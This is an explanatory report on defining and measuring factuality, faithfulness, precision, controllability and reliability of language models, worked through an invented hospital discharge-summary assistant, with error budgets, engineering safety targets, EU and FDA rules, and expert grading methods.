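# Factual, precise and controllable language models: setting, measuring and meeting reliability requirements in high-stakes use

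## What it means for a model's output to be factual, precise, controllable and reliable

A large language model is a program that takes a question, an instruction or a document and produces words that are likely to come next. People now use such programs to draft clinical notes, search case law and summarise company accounts, where a false sentence that reads well can do serious harm. Anyone deciding whether to use a model therefore has to ask whether its statements are true, whether they match the documents it received, whether anything important is missing, whether the output follows its instructions, and how dependably all this holds from one case to the next. The everyday words for these qualities overlap, and researchers use them inconsistently.

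In an example with invented figures, a hospital's assistant, a language model that receives the patient's record, drafts 2,000 discharge summaries a month. A discharge summary tells the patient and the family doctor why the patient came in, what the hospital did and which medicines to take now. Each draft contains about 30 claims, which makes about 60,000 claims a month. A claim is one short statement that someone can check by itself, such as "the patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day". A clinician reviews every draft before it goes out. Thirty claims per draft is not unusually high. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), annotators split short biographies averaging 110 to 155 words into 26 to 41 single facts each.

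### How a model produces text

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text $X$ as a product over its tokens:

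$$P(X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before it.

Suppose a model's draft so far ends with "The patient went home on apixaban", a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors prescribe both "5 mg twice a day" and "2.5 mg twice a day", so both are ordinary continuations. Which one is true depends on the patient, and no term in the product of token probabilities represents that. If the prompt includes the patient's record and the record contains the dose, those tokens make the correct dose more probable, often much more, but the product is still only the probability of the text.

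Training does not remove the gap between likely text and true text. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) explains that developers optimise models for coherent and fitting text, and that the training material mixes true statements with errors and fiction, with no explicit mechanism for telling them apart. Likely text is often true, which is one reason models are right as often as they are. But training to predict the next word also favours guessing over giving no answer.

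The biography experiment illustrates how much accuracy can vary between texts written in the same style. Min and colleagues asked for biographies of 183 people, using the same short prompt each time, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's answers overall, but the share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Supported and unsupported facts often appeared in the same sentence, and facts late in a biography were less often supported than early ones. The models date from early 2023, so their error rates are no guide to current systems. But a reader who does not already know the subject still cannot tell from the writing which biography is inaccurate.

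### True, supported and complete

*Factuality* is a statement's agreement with the world, and *faithfulness* is its agreement with the source text that the model received, whether or not that text is true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes the same distinction. It counts a statement without support in the source as a faithfulness error even if the statement is correct, and a false statement as a factuality error whatever the input contained. Three drafts from the invented hospital show how a statement can have one property without the other.

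| The draft | Faithful to the record? | Factual? | What a reviewer holding the record would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives metoprolol 50 mg, copied from a record with a typing error; the patient takes 25 mg | Yes | No | Nothing, since draft and record match |
| Mentions asthma, which the patient does have, but which appears nowhere in the record | No | Yes | A claim with no entry behind it |
| Gets every claim right and leaves out a penicillin allergy | Yes, every claim | Yes, every claim | Nothing, unless the reviewer looks for what is missing |

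The asthma statement is true, but it should still count as an error because the model had no evidence for it in this patient's record. A model that guesses like this will sooner or later attribute asthma to a patient who does not have it. The wrong dose of metoprolol, by contrast, was copied from the record. A perfectly faithful assistant will reproduce every mistake in its sources, and only a check against something outside the record, such as the patient, the pharmacy or the box of tablets, can find it.

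The allergy needs a second measure. *Factual precision* is the share of an output's claims that are correct. Min and colleagues compute it by splitting a response $y$ into a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and counting those that a chosen knowledge source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

This formula measures faithfulness if $C$ is the patient's record, and factuality if $C$ is a trustworthy account of the patient's actual condition. It also assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, but a hospital record may not, since two doctors' notes on the same afternoon can differ. The score also does not account for omissions from the response, a limitation that Min and colleagues acknowledge.

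*Factual recall* fills that gap by measuring the share of the required facts that the output contains. A required fact that the output leaves out is an *omission*. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) also weights the required facts by importance. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic, and the two ratings are combined into a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a summary must contain 20 facts and the draft has all of them except the allergy. Its factual precision is 100% and its plain recall is 19 out of 20, or 95%. If the allergy has the top rating on both scales (weight 1) and each of the other facts has a 2 on both (weight 0.25, with the scales counting equally), weighted recall is 4.75 out of 5.75, or about 83%. That is a better warning than 95%, but still a mild one for an omission that could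 put someone in intensive care. A fact can be dangerous to leave out without being central to the topic, so a hospital would want clinicians to set the weights.

The word *hallucination* can refer either to a plausible statement by a model that is false or to one that its source does not support. Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they define these terms differently. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that conflicts with real-world knowledge. *Hallucination to Truth* defines it as information that the evidence provided cannot verify, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) as information with no grounding in the model's training data. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) uses "faithfulness" to mean following the user's instructions. Two published hallucination rates may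 therefore measure different things.

*The Map of Misbelief* also objects to the distinction between faithfulness and factuality itself, arguing that it confuses the source of an error with the test that exposes it. Someone repairing a model should take this objection seriously, because a wrong dose in a draft might come from misreading the record or from a figure the model learned in training. Someone deciding whether to use the system first needs to know how often drafts fail each test, so they can mostly set the objection aside.

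### Three meanings of "precise"

An answer can be called precise because it contains few false claims (*factual precision*), gives exact detail (*specificity*), or contains exactly the information the reader asked for (*exact scope*). Suppose a reader asks which anticoagulant a patient takes and at what dose. "A drug against blood clots" contains nothing false, but it is not specific. "Apixaban 5 mg twice a day", followed by a true and detailed paragraph on the patient's kidneys, goes beyond the scope of the question.

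He and colleagues designed their benchmark to test scope. The model receives a list of claims and must write a text that contains all of them and nothing else. In a looser version, it may select only the relevant claims but still may not add any. One task swaps the names in a set of biographies, so the perfect answer credits Oscar Wilde with discovering quantum mechanics. An output can therefore be precise in scope and entirely faithful to the claims supplied, yet factually false.

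The trade-off between factual precision and specificity causes more trouble for someone comparing systems. If a draft makes 30 claims and three of them get a detail wrong (a dose, an appointment date and a laboratory value), its factual precision is 90%. Replacing the dose with "an anticoagulant", the date with "in the coming weeks" and the value with "slightly abnormal" raises factual precision to 100% if all three vaguer statements are true, but the draft no longer gives the patient a dose.

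Researchers have tried to put a number on what such a rewrite loses. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born, and score accuracy separately from informativeness. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows the field:

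$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

$E$ is the set of all things of the relevant type, and $E_c$ is the subset that fits the claim. Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores about 0.39, "born in England" about 0.28, and "is a person" zero. The measure suits encyclopedia facts, but the number of people who share a prescription has little to do with how badly a pharmacist needs to know the dose. Goren and colleagues accept that medical text needs its own measures.

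A model can sometimes avoid an error by being less precise. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. As Goren and colleagues note, the weaker claim that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been true and still informative. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, argue that a plain but less exact statement can serve the reader better than an exact one with "possibly" in front of it, because it is unclear what probability "possibly" stands for. Factual precision is not enough as the only score, however, because a model can score well by being vague. In an example from *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a speaker who knows almost nothing about a party can truthfully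 report between 2 and 97 guests. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting how much specificity the output retains alongside how much of it the evidence supports. The hospital would find a figure for factual precision hard to judge without figures for detail and omissions.

### Controllability

*Controllability* is how dependably an output changes as someone instructs or configures it to, in content, form, scope or caution. In the notation of Liang and colleagues the condition $C$ (not the knowledge source of the earlier formula) joins the preceding text in every step:

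$$P(X \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$$

The condition might be a limit of 300 words, a medicines list at the top, or plain language for the patient. Liang and colleagues treat control as independent of what the model knows, and the hospital case supports this. A draft can meet all three conditions but give the wrong dose, or be correct throughout but run to four pages.

Control also depends on how exact the instruction is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) separates three levels: what to express, how to express it and which words to use. For the assistant, these might be "be cautious about diagnoses", "mark any diagnosis that no test has confirmed" and "write 'unconfirmed' after it". On three small models, methods that adjust a model's internal activations lost most of their effect at the level of exact wording, while written instructions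 remained effective at all three levels. Showing that a system can sound cautious on request is therefore weak evidence that it will write "unconfirmed" where the hospital needs it.

### Why accuracy alone is not reliability

*Reliability* is how dependably a system does what people require of it under stated conditions. It includes how often, how predictably and how badly the system fails, whereas accuracy measures only how often it fails.

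Two versions of the hospital's assistant can be equally accurate but need different safeguards. Suppose each gets 95% of its summaries entirely right, so that 100 of the 2,000 drafts each month contain an error. Version A fails only on the 100 patients a month who arrive from another hospital with scanned paper records. The staff can identify these patients in advance, so a doctor can write their summaries by hand. Version B makes its 100 errors at random. If the hospital thoroughly checks 100 of its drafts, it will find about five of the errors and send out the other 95. Version B therefore needs a safeguard that covers every draft, either a full check of all 2,000 against the record or some signal that marks the doubtful ones.

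Real systems fall somewhere between the two. Version A's pattern is useful only if testing has established it and it stays the same, and a new scanner or a model update could change it. Version B would be much easier to manage if its stated confidence were lower on the drafts that turn out wrong, even at the same accuracy.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy is not enough to judge AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Accuracy does not show whether an agent fails predictably or randomly, or whether an error is a harmless formatting mistake or a deleted file. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They treat all four as independent of capability, so a modest system can be more reliable within its limits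 than a highly capable one. Summarising a patient record is a narrower job than most agents do, but the argument still applies, because 100 misspelt ward names and 100 missing allergies would produce the same 95% accuracy.

The figure also needs a unit. If 95% of *summaries* are free of error, the hospital has 100 flawed drafts a month. If instead 95% of *claims* are correct, the average draft contains one and a half false claims, and the reviewing clinicians have 3,000 to find every month.

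## Turning possible harm into a required error rate

Before the hospital can judge whether its assistant is reliable enough, it has to decide how many errors it will tolerate. Safety engineers make such decisions by listing the ways a system can hurt someone, grading them by the seriousness of the harm, and setting a maximum frequency for each grade. Because a clinician checks every draft, the hospital can then work backwards from the number of errors it allows to reach patients to the number it can allow in drafts.

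### Grading errors by the harm they could do

Engineers list possible failures using a method called failure modes and effects analysis. For each way an output can go wrong, they write down the likely cause, the consequence, how someone would notice it, and the safeguard that would stop it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) surveys how this and other established methods apply to AI. It counts unacceptable conduct as failure along with wrong output, so a summary that reveals another patient's diagnosis fails even if every word is true.

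The grade should depend on what would happen if someone acted on the error, rather than on how large the error looks. A misplaced decimal point changes one character of the draft but can multiply a dose by ten. The hospital's grades, with invented limits, might look like this.

| Grade | Example | Limit in released summaries | Errors at 2,000 summaries a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Penicillin allergy missing; ten times the right dose | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
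| Moderate | Follow-up appointment in the wrong month | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| Minor | Ward name misspelt | 1 in 10 | 200 |

It would be simpler to combine the grades into one score. Pan and colleagues give the usual formula, in which risk is the probability of a violation times its expected severity:

$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Rabanser and colleagues use the same product for AI agents, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On those weights, four misspelt ward names per 1,000 summaries carry the same risk, 0.001, as one missing allergy, but no hospital would accept one more missing allergy in return for four fewer misspelt ward names. Rabanser and colleagues avoid a similar problem by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score and treating any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard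 constraint. The hospital can avoid it by setting a separate limit for each severity grade.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a judgement about tolerable harm and cannot be calculated, but arithmetic can show how much harm it allows. Two severe errors a month make 24 a year. If pharmacists, family doctors and patients notice nine out of ten of them in time, two or three patients a year still come to serious harm. Whoever signs off the limit should see that number next to it.

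### The error budget

Let $t$ be the limit for released summaries and $r$ the share of severe errors that reviewers catch and correct. Only the errors that reviewers miss reach patients, so the highest tolerable rate in drafts is

$$q = \frac{t}{1-r}$$

With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and reviewers who catch 80%, $q$ is 0.001 divided by 0.2, which is 0.005, or 1 draft in 200. This allows ten drafts with a severe error out of 2,000 a month, of which the reviewers catch eight and release two.

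The same budget can be stated per claim. If each of a draft's $n$ claims has the same probability $p$ of being a severe error, and the errors are independent, the probability that the draft contains at least one is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For 30 claims and a $q$ of 0.005, $p$ is about 0.000167, or 1 claim in 6,000. This matches the monthly totals of ten errors among 60,000 claims.

These figures make ordinary accuracy scores easier to judge. A system that gets 95% of its summaries entirely right still produces 100 flawed drafts a month, and it meets the requirement only if at most ten of them contain a severe error. Even a factual precision of 99.9% leaves 60 false claims a month, of which no more than one in six may be severe.

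The per-claim limit does not cover omissions, so they need a share of the ten drafts a month that may contain a severe error. If the hospital divides the ten equally, five may contain a severe false claim, which is 1 claim in 12,000, and five may have a severe omission. Reviewers may also catch the two kinds of error at different rates. If they catch 80% of false claims but only half of omissions, which are harder to see, they would release an average of one severe false claim and 2.5 severe omissions a month, above the combined limit of two. To keep each kind to one released error a month, the hospital could tolerate only two drafts with a severe omission, or 1 draft in 1,000.

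Along with an error limit, the hospital should also specify minimum coverage, the share of requests that the assistant must answer. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system declines to answer or passes the case to a person because it lacks support for a conclusion. That is sensible for a single doubtful dose, but an assistant that declined all 2,000 summaries would meet the error limit without producing any.

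### If reviewers catch less, or errors cluster

The calculation is very sensitive to the reviewers' catch rate. If it falls from 80% to 60%, the share of errors they miss doubles from 20% to 40%, and so does the number of severe errors that reach patients. Each of the following limits leads to two released errors a month.

| Severe errors that reviewers catch | Drafts that may contain one | Number a month | Limit per claim, if independent |
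|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 50 | 40 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 80% | 1 in 200 | 10 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 4 | 1 in 15,000 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 30,000 |

The hospital therefore has to measure the 80% figure with its own reviewers, using realistic drafts that contain severe errors. If reviewers easily spot misspelt names but overlook wrong but plausible doses, an average over all errors would overstate how often they catch severe ones.

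Errors also tend to cluster, because one badly scanned page can cause mistakes in several claims in the same draft. If each flawed draft contained three severe errors, the ten flawed drafts that the budget allows would contain 30, or 1 in 2,000 claims. A contract limit of 1 in 6,000 claims would then be three times as strict as the hospital intended. It is safer to set the limit per summary, because harm reaches the patient through the summary, and to use the per-claim figure only as a guide.

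Clustering among patients is more dangerous because the overall error rate can still be acceptable. Suppose all ten severe errors occur among the 100 patients a month who arrive with scanned paper records. The assistant meets the overall limit of 1 draft in 200, but one in ten of these patients has a severe error in the draft. After review, one in 50 of them still goes home with the error uncorrected, which is 20 times the rate the hospital allows for this. The hospital can prevent this by applying the limit separately to each group of patients it can identify in advance.

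### Targets in industry and aviation

Engineers have set numerical targets of this kind for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers protective functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too far. It defines four safety integrity levels. For functions that are seldom needed, each level corresponds to a range for the probability that the function fails when it is needed.

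| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Rabanser and colleagues put the requirement for level 4 at a probability below 1 in 100,000, the strict end of the range. Functions that operate frequently or continuously have a separate scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

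The reviewer is the protective function here, equivalent to the valve, and the assistant's severe errors are the events that call for protection. The scale therefore applies to the reviewer, and the assistant's 1 in 200 does not make it level 2. A reviewer who misses 20% of severe errors fails too often even for level 1. An engineer would add another barrier, such as a simple program that compares the allergies in the draft with the allergy field in the record.

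Aviation's best-known target, which Rabanser and colleagues also cite, is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It was derived in a similar way to the hospital's. The regulators' guidance starts from the historical record, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divides this rate equally among them. The limit of one per billion hours therefore applies to each type of failure, and the limit for the whole aircraft is 100 times higher.

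### What carries over to language models

Defining a target transfers well to language models. Pan and colleagues consider a reliability claim meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The claim "The assistant is 99.5% reliable" has none of these. A usable requirement would allow a severe error, as defined by the hospital's clinicians, in at most 1 in 200 draft summaries for adult patients with complete electronic records, and would specify the test for showing that this limit is met.

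Turning a count of failures into a rate also requires a measure of use. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the self-driving cars that four companies tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Each time a car left autonomous mode, the company had to report a "disengagement". Waymo reported the most, 224, while Zoox reported 58. But Waymo had driven so much further that its rate was the lowest of the four, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles against 0.593 for Zoox. Similarly, a hospital that collects complaints about bad summaries can't calculate a complaint rate unless it also records how many summaries it released.

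Assuming that failures are independent is much less safe for language models than for machine parts. Engineers reach very low failure rates partly by combining components that fail for unrelated reasons. If two independent checks each miss 20% of severe errors, together they miss only 4%. The hospital might add a second copy of the model to check the drafts before the reviewers do, and conclude that it can tolerate a severe error in 1 draft in 40, or 50 a month. But Pan and colleagues report recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the reviewers also miss exactly the errors the second copy misses, because those errors are the most plausible, the combined miss rate stays at 20%. Ten severe errors a month would then reach patients, five times the limit.

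Dependence also makes trends harder to detect. In the self-driving data, Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the apparent fall in Waymo's disengagement rate, about 2% a month, from no change.

The comparison with engineering is weakest for software. IEC 61508 applies its failure probabilities to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. It treats software faults as systematic, meaning that the same conditions trigger the same fault every time, and at higher levels it requires more rigorous development and checking instead of a measured failure rate. Aviation takes a similar approach. Engineers can compare a flight computer's code line by line with its specification, but nobody can do this for the billions of learned numbers in a language model, so the evidence that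 the model is reliable has to come mainly from testing its output. With enough drafts, testing can support a limit of 1 in 200, but no practical amount of testing could support a limit of 1 in a billion.

Test results also go out of date sooner for a language model than for an aircraft part. The part keeps its design until someone formally changes it, whereas a model's supplier may update it several times a year, and the hospital may rewrite the prompt in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues hold that a change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the documents the system uses requires new tests of whatever the change affects. They treat each change as a repair, which can also make the system worse.

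### Absolute limit, human parity or net benefit

So far the hospital has used an absolute limit. Another common standard is that the system must perform at least as well as a qualified person, and a third is that patients must be better off overall than under present practice. The choice of standard can reverse the decision. Suppose the hospital finds 3 severe errors per 1,000 summaries that its doctors wrote without the assistant, while the assistant with review produces 2 per 1,000. The assistant fails the absolute limit of 1 per 1,000 but does better than the doctors.

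The best argument against an absolute limit is that enforcing it would make the hospital keep a practice that releases six severe errors a month and reject one that releases four. A defender can answer that a fixed limit stops a hospital from using its own poor performance as an excuse. The limit is also less arbitrary than it looks if it is derived from experience, as aviation regulators derived theirs from past accidents. But that answer works only if the limit is achievable. If the doctors do not meet it either, the hospital cannot consistently refuse a better assistant and leave the doctors' practice as it is.

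The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering parity with clinicians as a standard for medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that the agency suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. The agency leaves open whether the clinicians should be generalists or specialists, and whether to test the device alone or the clinician and device together. The hospital should test the two together, comparing doctors who correct drafts with doctors who write alone, because its patients receive reviewed summaries.

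Equal error rates can hide very different errors. A doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, while a fault in the model can affect all 2,000 summaries at once. People may also be better at noticing a tired colleague's mistakes than a model's fluent ones. Requiring parity for each grade of severity and each group of patients meets part of this objection, but it does not remove the risk of a fault shared across summaries. A hospital that adopts parity therefore also needs a rule for switching the assistant off.

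Net benefit includes advantages that an error rate leaves out. If each draft saves a doctor ten minutes, the hospital gains more than 300 hours a month for other care. The moral objection is that small gains for many people can then outweigh serious harm to a few who never agreed to the exchange. The practical objection is that saved minutes are easy to count, while a harmful omission may be discovered months later or never. The reply to these objections is that current practice also harms patients who did not agree to it, and that refusing an improvement harms people too. Even so, it would be hard to justify missing allergies by the time saved. The most defensible approach is for the hospital to set a ceiling on severe errors, compare it with its doctors' measured rate, and test the net benefit of systems that stay below the ceiling.

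The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) welcomes the idea, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, who would save money under such a policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency has proposed this exchange before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The rarity of severe errors gives some reason for reluctance. If the true rate is two released severe errors a month, four or more will occur by chance in about one month in seven. Even if someone noticed every error, the hospital would need many months to establish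 that the rate had doubled.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. As adopted, the article sets no numerical threshold. The Act's rules on risk management require the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the provider has to make a calculation much like the hospital's.

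These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The delay allows time to put the necessary standards in place, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Those standards may eventually include more detail on how to measure accuracy.

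Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that medical devices with AI remain within the AI Act's high-risk rules. They belong to the group with the later date and must also satisfy the EU's medical device regulations. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission will be able to limit the AI Act's application where the two sets of rules contain similar requirements.

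In the United States, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should document about AI-enabled devices, from design to monitoring after release. It sets no general accuracy figure, and it is not binding because it is a draft marked "not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency had made finishing the draft a priority for the next 12 months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. A related document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers plans that manufacturers submit in advance for later changes to a device.

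The suggestions about median clinicians and monitoring come from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026, open for comment until 19 October. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate regulatory expectations. The paper ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz compares this with ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. She objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should derive a device's acceptance criteria, a question she thinks should come before any discussion of test methods.

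These rules might not apply to the hospital's assistant. The FDA regulates software according to its intended medical use, and Innolitics thinks a documentation tool may not be a medical device. In that case, no regulator would review the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, and the hospital would have to justify the figure to its own clinicians and patients.

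## Deciding what counts as an error and building the expert reference

The hospital's limit of one severe error in 200 drafts is of little use until its clinicians agree on what counts as an error. Suppose a draft says a patient "recovered", while the last note in the record reads "fever gone, still coughing". One doctor will accept the word and another will mark it false. The hospital therefore needs written rules for such cases. It also needs an *expert reference*, meaning the answers, rubrics or judgements from qualified people that graders use to score the drafts.

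### Choosing the unit and the cases

A grader can give one verdict on the whole draft, check it claim by claim, or use a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading an answer. The hospital's limit applies to whole summaries, so a single verdict fits it but doesn't show what went wrong. Checking each claim finds false statements but misses omissions. A criterion such as "states the penicillin allergy" can catch an omission, but only if an expert thought to include it. The hospital can check claims to find false statements and use criteria to find omissions, then record whether each summary contains a severe error of either kind.

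The test cases should be a random sample of actual discharges, with enough patients from each group that has its own limit, such as those with scanned paper records. Many published test sets are selected differently. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models and could submit only those that the models got wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 submissions, which reviewers then cut down. This is a sensible way to compare strong models, but the error rate on such questions doesn't show how often a model errs in ordinary work. The hospital would have the same problem if it built its test from the most difficult patients its doctors could remember.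 It should test difficult cases too, but score them separately.

### Writing the reference and grading against it

An expert can write the reference from the patient's record before seeing any draft, or can correct a version prepared by someone else. Correcting is quicker, but a clinician who starts from the assistant's draft may overlook facts that the draft omits. The time needed to write a reference depends on the document. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long professional documents, reports that a proficient lawyer needs more than ten hours to summarise a complex case, and that experts spent more than ten hours on the rubric for that one task. A discharge summary is far shorter, so a doctor could reasonably list the facts that the summary must contain for each test case: the diagnosis, the treatment, every medicine with its dose, every allergy and every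 follow-up appointment.

The experts also have to decide whether they are checking faithfulness or factuality. They can check faithfulness against the record alone, but to check factuality, a pharmacist would have to confirm the medicines of at least some patients with the pharmacy or the patients.

Two clinicians then grade each draft without seeing each other's verdicts. If the hospital wants to compare the assistant with its doctors, the graders should not know whether the assistant or a doctor wrote each summary. For every error, they note its type (false claim, unsupported claim or omission), its severity and the entry in the record that proves it. Noting the entry saves time when the graders disagree, because often one has just found a page that the other missed. A third clinician decides the cases that discussion does not settle. The team should keep the two original verdicts as well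 as the final one so that it can calculate how well the graders agree.

### Scoring claim by claim

Min and colleagues established claim-level scoring for long texts with *FActScore*, whose formula for factual precision appeared earlier. In its automated form, one language model splits a biography into single facts, a search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a model judges whether the passages support each fact. Two methods from 2024 extended this to answers on almost any subject. SAFE, from Google DeepMind and its academic partners, rewrites each fact to make sense by itself, drops facts irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions and advice, which *FActScore* would try to check as facts. Unlike the weighted recall of Jafari and colleagues, neither method compares an answer with a list of required facts.

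The procedure is much the same whether a person or a program carries it out:

1. Split the text into claims, each of which states one thing.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "He should stop it before the procedure" becomes "The patient should stop apixaban before the colonoscopy".
3. Find the evidence for or against the claim.
4. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.

For the hospital, the third step has to search the patient's record, because a web search cannot show which dose this patient takes.

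Here is an invented draft, much shorter than the usual 30 claims: "The patient came in with pneumonia and recovered on doxycycline. He takes apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day for atrial fibrillation. He has asthma. He needs another chest X-ray in six weeks."

| Claim | Entry in the record | Label | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient came in with pneumonia | Pneumonia | Supported | |
| The patient received doxycycline | Doxycycline | Supported | |
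| The patient recovered | "Fever gone, still coughing" | Disputed | Minor |
| The patient takes apixaban | Apixaban | Supported | |
| His apixaban dose is 2.5 mg twice a day | 5 mg twice a day | Contradicted | Severe |
| He takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation | Atrial fibrillation | Supported | |
| The patient has asthma | None | No evidence | Moderate |
| He needs another chest X-ray in six weeks | X-ray in six weeks | Supported | |

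Five of the eight claims have clear support, so factual precision is 62.5%, or 75% if the graders accept "recovered". Suppose the expert's list has five required facts: the pneumonia, the doxycycline, apixaban at 5 mg twice a day, a penicillin allergy and the X-ray. The draft contains three, so recall is 60%. The wrong dose lowers both scores because the draft makes a false claim and omits the correct dose. In its tally of severe errors, the hospital should count the dose once, as a false claim, and the missing allergy once, as an omission.

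The score also depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If the three claims about apixaban are counted as one, the draft has six claims, of which three have clear support, and its precision falls from 62.5% to 50% even though the text is the same. Ruan and colleagues criticise existing methods for splitting text without considering how much detail the task requires. A hospital comparing two assistants can limit the problem by fixing the splitting rules in advance, for instance that a medicine, its dose and its purpose are always three claims. Counting severe errors per summary avoids the problem, because the draft has one wrong dose however the grader divides it.

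### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric starts from what an expert would want in a good answer, so it can cover omissions, caution and tone as well as false statements. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote the rubrics, and the benchmark groups its results into seven themes and five axes of evaluation. A subset of 1,000 difficult conversations forms a separate test. The survey's main criticism of average scores is that a good average can conceal weak performance in emergencies, and HealthBench's results support this.

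A rubric's total score can hide a missing allergy in the same way, so the hospital should mark some criteria as mandatory and report failures on them separately. It can borrow HealthBench's practice of having physicians specify, case by case, what a good answer must contain. The HealthBench rubrics themselves would not help much, because they grade replies in conversations.

ExpertLongBench is closer to the hospital's work. It contains 1,050 cases from 11 tasks in nine domains, including law, finance, medicine and chemistry, and each case comes with a human-written reference document. Experts developed the rubrics for six of the tasks, and Ruan and colleagues refined established evaluation protocols for the other five. One of those five tasks is writing clinical notes. The clinical notes task has 100 cases with an average of 29 checklist items each, which is close to the number of claims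 in one of the hospital's drafts.

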